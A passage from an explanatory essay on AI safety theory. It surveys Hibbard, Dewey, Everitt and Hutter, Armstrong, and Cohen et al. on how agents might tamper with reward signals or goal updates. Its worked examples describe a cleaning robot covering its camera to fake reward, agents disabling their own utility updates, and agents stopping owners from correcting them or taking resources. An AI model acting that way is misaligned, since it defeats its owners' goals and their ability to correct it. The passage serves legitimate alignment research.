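The agent adds these scores to its record of actions and observations and finds the most probable program for the expanded record, h′. This program has to account for the scores as well as the readings, so it includes a model of the agent's own value calculations. The agent uses it to predict the score that each possible action would receive:

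v(ha) = Σ r × P(next score is r | h′, a), summed over all possible scores r

The agent then takes the action with the largest v(ha), without looking further ahead. If its scores rose each time it added memory, it can predict that adding more will raise them again. Hibbard compares this to estimating how strong a chess program would be with a deeper search before anyone builds it.

The most recent scores are the least reliable, because they depend on very few steps. In the example, a reading of "low" at step 4 would cut the score for step 3 from 10 to about 5.3. An action with immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits, such as switching off the pump to repair it, will look like a mistake until the benefits arrive.

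### Does this protect the updates?

In the full design, u is the three-argument function that has modelled people judge a possible future. The agent scores step i using the model and the judges it had just before that step:

ov(i) = [Σ γ^(j−i) × u(h_{i−1}, h_{i−1}, h_j), summed from j = i to j = t] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Hibbard gives a score of 0 to actions that appear to have made people easier to please. The remaining scores come from a series of utility functions, each slightly more up to date than the last. He argues that the agent will therefore learn the updating procedure rather than any single utility function. Its updates would then be consistent with the actions it chooses, so it would be less likely to interfere with the updates. An agent that held the judges fixed would lack this consistency.

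This removes one source of conflict, but probably not the main one. Each action still gets its score from the goal the agent had just before it, applied to everything that happens afterwards. If the agent once disabled its updates, its later actions would have served the old goal, which would also have scored the result. In the earlier example, disabling the updates would score 9 and allowing them 7. An agent that had tried this, or whose model generalised to it from similar cases, would learn that disabling updates scores higher.

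Hibbard leaves out any action that directly edits the agent's program. He concedes that no simple filter could remove indirect ways of changing it, such as building another agent to perform "brain surgery" on the first.

Hibbard also writes the updating rule as a single, fixed utility function, to which his proposition applies. The function scores each history using the model and judges from one step earlier, and gives 0 if people seem to have become easier to please. An agent with unlimited computing power would keep this function, and so keep the rule. But the model now comes from the imagined future that the agent is scoring, so the agent has a reason to prefer futures that give it a model that makes things look better than they are, much as the tank agent used the delusion box to avoid bad news. His test for corrupted judges wouldn't detect this, because it holds the model fixed while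 comparing the judges.

### What Hibbard could not prove

Hibbard gives four reasons why the proposition doesn't apply to the self-modeling agent. The agent only approximates the best action, and it learns its values from past scores instead of calculating them by looking ahead. The environment can alter the agent through means other than its observations, and the agent can choose actions at random.

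Hibbard added random choices because a rival with more computing power could predict an agent that always follows a fixed rule. He illustrates this with a game in which two players each lay down a penny, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose every time, but one who chooses heads or tails with equal probability will win half the time.

Hibbard suggests ways to reduce the risk from the other differences. Designers could delay the agent's release until its estimated errors were small enough. Before then, they could force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on it, so that it learned how each affects its scores. The agent could test outside computers before relying on them to run parts of its program. He warns against building in a rule that the agent must acquire more resources, because it might take them from people. It should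 acquire more only when it expects them to serve its goal.

He doesn't expect a proof that any agent in the real world will keep to its design as it evolves. He argues that practical AI will probably depend on statistical learning, so its safety may have to rest on statistical confidence as well.

### Agents that are part of the world

Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical approach in 2012, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. They dropped the division between agent and environment. The environment runs the agent's program and produces a new version of the agent at every step, which may include new memories, altered code or different hardware. The history is simply a sequence of agents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and its value is

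v(π₁…π_t) = Σ ρ(π_{t+1} | π₁…π_t) × [γ_{t+1} × u(π₁…π_{t+1}) + v(π₁…π_{t+1})]

where the sum runs over every agent that the environment might produce next, and γ_{t+1} is the discount for that step. The designers choose the first program, π₁, to have the largest value among programs up to a certain length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

This framework covers cases that Hibbard's proposition excludes. If a power surge corrupts the tank agent's code, a technician installs a new version, or the agent rewrites itself, the environment has produced a different next agent. The utility function is part of the designers' calculation, so the best first program might rewrite itself freely if that led to a better sequence by their standard.

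Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, the probability of each next agent. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that very little is known about ρ. Hibbard's self-modeling agent can estimate the effects of changes to itself from its own record, but that record can't include a change that destroyed it. The agent would have to learn about such changes by watching other machines. Hibbard expects it to do so, because its preference for short programs favours a single explanation for changes to itself and to the agents it observes.

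## How does this compare with other ways to stop an agent gaming its signals?

Hibbard's agent has a goal about the world, so a false signal does not satisfy it. A cleaning robot designed this way would not achieve its goal by covering its own camera, because the room would still be dirty. Other researchers wanted an agent to learn its goal from people, which means relying on signals that the agent might corrupt.

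The robot finds chalk marks on the floor. They may be dirt, which its owner wants gone, or a child's drawing, which the owner wants to keep. The robot can scrub the marks off or leave them, and it can do either with its camera lens open or covered. A program checks the camera's picture and sends a reward of 1 if it finds nothing the owner would object to, and 0 otherwise. When the lens is covered, the program finds nothing wrong and always sends 1. The robot assigns probability 0.8 to the marks being dirt.

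A reward-maximising robot expects a reward of 0.8 if it scrubs with the lens open, 0.2 if it leaves the marks with the lens open, and 1 if it covers the lens. It therefore covers the lens, and its reward no longer depends on the floor.

Suppose Hibbard's designers give the robot the goal "there are no marks on the floor". Scrubbing is worth 1 whether the lens is open or covered, so the robot gains nothing by covering it. But the designers had to decide in advance that marks are dirt. If the marks are a drawing, the robot will scrub it off and give itself full utility.

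### An agent that is unsure what to value

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey objected to reinforcement learning because it can only produce an agent whose goal is reward. An owner may reward a robot for clean floors, but the robot will clean only as a means to the reward and will stop if it finds an easier way to get it.

His alternative, the value learner, starts with many possible utility functions. Its designers also give it a rule for working out how likely each one is to be the right one, given the history. The value of a history is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by these probabilities:

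U(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u(h), summed over every candidate u

According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent plans by scoring each possible future with the probabilities that would hold if that future came about. For the cleaning robot, one candidate utility function gives 1 to a scrubbed floor and 0 to a marked one, and the other does the reverse.

Hibbard remarked that a value learner is equivalent to an agent with a single fixed utility function. He was right, because its formula gives every history one number and its rule for weighing evidence never changes. His proof that an agent with unlimited computing power keeps its goal therefore applies to a value learner too. Such an agent has no reason to remove its ability to learn, because learning is part of its goal.

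But the equivalence doesn't show that the single function is a good one. Suppose the evidence rule treats every reward as correct. If the robot covers its lens and receives 1, the rule implies that the marks were a drawing if the robot left them, or dirt if it scrubbed the floor. Either way, the history scores 1. Every history's score equals its reward, so this value learner behaves exactly like the reward-maximising robot.

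A different rule might ignore any reward that arrives while the lens is covered. The robot would then still assign a probability of 0.8 to the marks being dirt, so scrubbing would be worth 0.8 with or without the cover. This rule works only because its designers thought of the cover. Under Dewey's approach, designers write down what counts as evidence about a goal instead of the goal itself, and they would have to anticipate every way of spoiling that evidence.

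### Value reinforcement learning

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter looked for a rule that works without a list of forbidden tricks. Their agent tries to maximise a true utility function, u*, that it never observes. As in their chess example, an inner reward ř passes through a signal the agent can alter, and the agent receives r. Here ř is u*(s), the true utility of the state s, so r is possibly corrupt evidence about u*.

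The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- **B** predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in that state. The state includes the condition of the camera.
- **C** concerns what the owner wants. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, before the reward arrives. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give state s the value r.

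B and C are equal when the lens is open. The robot predicts that a scrubbed floor will earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the candidate under which a scrubbed floor is good also has a probability of 0.8. If the robot covers the lens, B rises to 1, but C doesn't change. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency preserving if B and C are equal in every state that might result, and they allow the agent to take only such actions.

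| Action | Predicted probability of a reward of 1 (B) | Probability that the owner approves (C) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub, lens open | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Leave the marks, lens open | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Scrub, lens covered | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Leave the marks, lens covered | 1 | 0.2 | No |

The robot takes the best allowed action, which is to scrub with the lens open.

Their main theorem shows why this removes the incentive to tamper. Without the constraint, the value of an action is

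V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over all s, r and u

By Bayes' theorem, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). If the action is allowed, B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so the two cancel. Summing over the possible rewards then leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears, so the agent can gain only by reaching states that have high utility under the likely utility functions. Everitt and Hutter also prove that without the constraint the value learner is equivalent to a reinforcement learner, as in the robot's case.

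The cancellation is a version of Armstrong's principle that an agent shouldn't expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about what is valuable. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't make you believe there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. A self-deluding agent is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

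The designers have to supply C, which must agree with B whenever the sensors are working properly, but they don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or interpret the agent's internal states. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in a few situations where tampering is ruled out and calculating C from its predictions there. For the cleaning robot, one such situation is enough. If the robot assigns probability 0.8 to getting a reward of 1 for a scrubbed floor, the "dirt" candidate must have probability 0.8.

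They tested the theorem in a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with a reward signal that was unaltered, reversed, stuck at its lowest value of −3, or stuck at its highest value of 3. The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the signal stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered C almost exactly from two well-chosen honest states, and under most settings it was allowed only actions that left the signal unaltered. The simulation supports the calculations, but they specified the possible kinds of tampering in advance and let the agent move to any state, so it provides little evidence about an agent that has to learn how its sensors work.

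The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward; longer sequences were left for later work. It also assumes that at least one action is allowed, and requiring an exact match can make that assumption hard to meet. Suppose the robot overhears the owner praising the drawing, and now predicts that scrubbing will earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. If C stays at 0.8, even honest scrubbing fails the test.

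Another assumption is that signals go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes. If a sock fell on the lens, the robot would treat the resulting rewards as genuine.

The test can also miss some tampering. If the robot thought dirt and a drawing equally likely, it could reverse the reward signal, and both B and C would still be 0.5. The robot would gain nothing by reversing the signal, but it would then learn the opposite of what the owner wanted. In the simulation, the test usually excluded reversed signals only because the candidates were not equally likely.

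Everitt and Hutter also recognised that one candidate goal might be the reward signal itself, which would fit any reward the agent could receive. To rule it out, they require every candidate to depend only on the world outside the agent's sensors. They then give a short proof that an agent with such a goal has no reason to deceive itself, which they present as a formal version of Hibbard's argument. Hibbard told them that his model-based functions were different in spirit, but they thought a similar argument applied to both. Value reinforcement learning therefore keeps the requirement that goals concern the world, applies it to a whole set of possible goals, and uses the rewards to choose among them.

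### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt and Hutter later wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. It represents the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, circles are everything else, and an arrow means that one thing may affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

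The cleaning robot's diagram has two relevant chains:

- action → floor → picture → reward
- action → lens → picture → reward

The owner wants the robot to use the chain through the floor. The diagram shows that the chain through the lens also exists, but not that the robot will use it. An arrow only means that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that an agent has one.

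The researchers illustrate this with an agent on a grid that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain square, which works like taping a small picture to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

One solution is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions does the job reliably, the reward function can give reward only while the agent follows that sequence. This proves that a tamper-proof reward function exists, but programming the sequence directly would usually be easier.

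The other solution is Hibbard's, which they call belief-based rewards because the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. They write that Hibbard had shown how this works only "in specific cases", and they set out more general conditions:

- **The reward function must read the beliefs correctly.** Otherwise, the robot could earn reward by entering a state of belief that the function mistakes for "the floor is clean".
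- **The observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.** A belief can't contain information that the history lacks.
- **The beliefs must affect the world only through the agent's actions.** If other people could read them, the robot might have a reason to change its beliefs in order to influence those people.

These conditions restate the identification problem in terms of the reward function. The diagrams show where the beliefs must be read correctly, but not how to do it.

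The analysis also makes the risk of changing models more precise. Suppose the robot represents its belief about the floor as two numbers, with "clean" first, so (0.9, 0.1) means the floor is probably clean. After further training, the robot's new model might put "dirty" first. An unchanged reward function would then reward the robot for a dirty floor.

A robot that takes a change of model into account when planning may try to keep its old model, or to change its reward function to match the new one. A robot that ignores the change will accept the new model, so its owners have to make sure the reward function still fits. If the robot can also edit the program that computes its reward, the researchers have it score future floors with its present program, as the realistic and ignorant agents described earlier do.

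The causal analysis also covers agents that learn their goal from people, as Dewey's does. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn a reward function while they optimise it. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent's actions can't change what it should expect to learn. The causal analysis describes two ways to make learning uninfluenceable.

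In direct learning, the robot treats what the owner wants as a fixed but unknown fact, and uses the owner's signals only as information about it. It has a reason to keep its lens open, because a covered lens gives it no information. But the robot's designers have to specify how signals relate to the owner's wishes, including signals that the robot has tampered with. The robot can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the owner's wishes. It might also value information so much that it interrogates the owner by force.

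The other way is counterfactual, in that the robot predicts what reward program it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless policy, such as standing by the door with its lens open, and then pursues that program's goal. Covering the lens now can't change what would have happened. But the robot may ignore a real correction from its owner if the owner wouldn't have made it in the imagined case.

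Several of these methods can be combined, and the researchers conclude that, under their assumptions, the resulting agent would have no motive to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs. They leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Can rewards ever identify the goal?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from rewards faces an ambiguity that no observation can resolve. People send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and every reward it receives will be consistent with that conclusion.

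The cleaning robot might explain its past rewards as depending either on the floor or on the picture. Both explanations fit everything it has seen as long as the lens has stayed open. Covering the lens over a marked floor would show which is right.

The test can be worthwhile even if the robot thinks the picture explanation is unlikely. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.8 per round, and the robot gives the picture explanation a probability of 0.01. If it covers the lens for one round and rewards depend on the floor, it loses 0.8 once. If rewards depend on the picture, it gains 0.2 in that round and in every later one. The test is worthwhile if 0.01 × 0.2 × T is greater than 0.99 × 0.8, where T is the number of rounds, including the test. The robot will cover its lens if it expects to work for more than 396 rounds. This calculation leaves out the chance that the owner notices and switches the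 robot off, which could make the test not worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, and raise concerns about all of them:

- **Myopia.** The agent cares only about reward in the near future.
- **Imitation learning.** The agent copies what people do.
- **Quantilization.** The agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.
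- **Risk aversion.** The agent avoids actions that might turn out badly.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** The agent infers people's goals from their behaviour.

In an article republished by The Decoder, they wrote that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they reason that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, though this depends on two assumptions. A robot with a covered lens would have a reason to stop anyone from uncovering it, and more resources would always make the robot slightly more likely to succeed. But the argument concerns an agent that could win such a contest, and a cleaning robot probably could not.

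Hibbard's agent avoids this ambiguity if its designers describe the goal in words, because it doesn't have to work out what a reward refers to. But the ambiguity returns if the designers use labelled examples, such as the pump inspector's log, to match that description to the agent's model.

### Utility functions for universal agents

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines AIXI by the reward it maximises. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite the 2022 argument as a reason to look for a wider class of agents. They also note that AI alignment may require a utility function that users can specify.

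Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with any continuous function of the whole history, which may be infinitely long. "Continuous" means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, a robot that earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

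Wyeth and Hutter mention a 2012 conference paper by Hibbard, Mennen's version of AIXI and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents as earlier suggestions for other utility functions, and write that their own work "subsumes all of these examples". For Hibbard's utility functions, this seems right if the environment model stays fixed. His agent adds up discounted utilities between 0 and 1, so the distant future can change the total only slightly, which makes the total a continuous function of the history. However, he predicts with the single most probable program, while Wyeth and Hutter use a weighted mixture.

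But their result does not show which utility function to choose. A robot that values a clean camera image and one that values a clean floor can both have continuous utility functions, so an optimal policy exists for each. The first robot's optimal policy may involve covering the lens. Designers still need Hibbard's argument, or a competing one, to justify choosing the second robot's utility function.

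With the wider class, designers must also decide what utility to give a history that ends because a program produces no further output, a choice that was not apparent with rewards. Martin and colleagues interpreted such an ending as the agent's death. It can also be read as the program failing to make a prediction, so that the agent knows nothing about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral, an established method for handling this kind of ignorance, amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

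The interpretations can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the cleaning robot scores 0.5 for each step on the landing and 1 for each step on the stairs, but each attempt at the stairs has an even chance of ending the history before the robot scores. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always cleaning the landing has an expected value of 0.5. If an ended history adds nothing more to the score, always cleaning the stairs has an expected value of 1/3, so the robot stays on the landing.

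If the robot instead assumes the worst continuation, it still expects at least 0.5 for every missing step, because 0.5 is the lowest score on its scale. The stairs are then worth 2/3, and the robot prefers them. The pessimistic assumption makes the robot reckless because its designers gave breaking down no score. In the usual case, where the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value.
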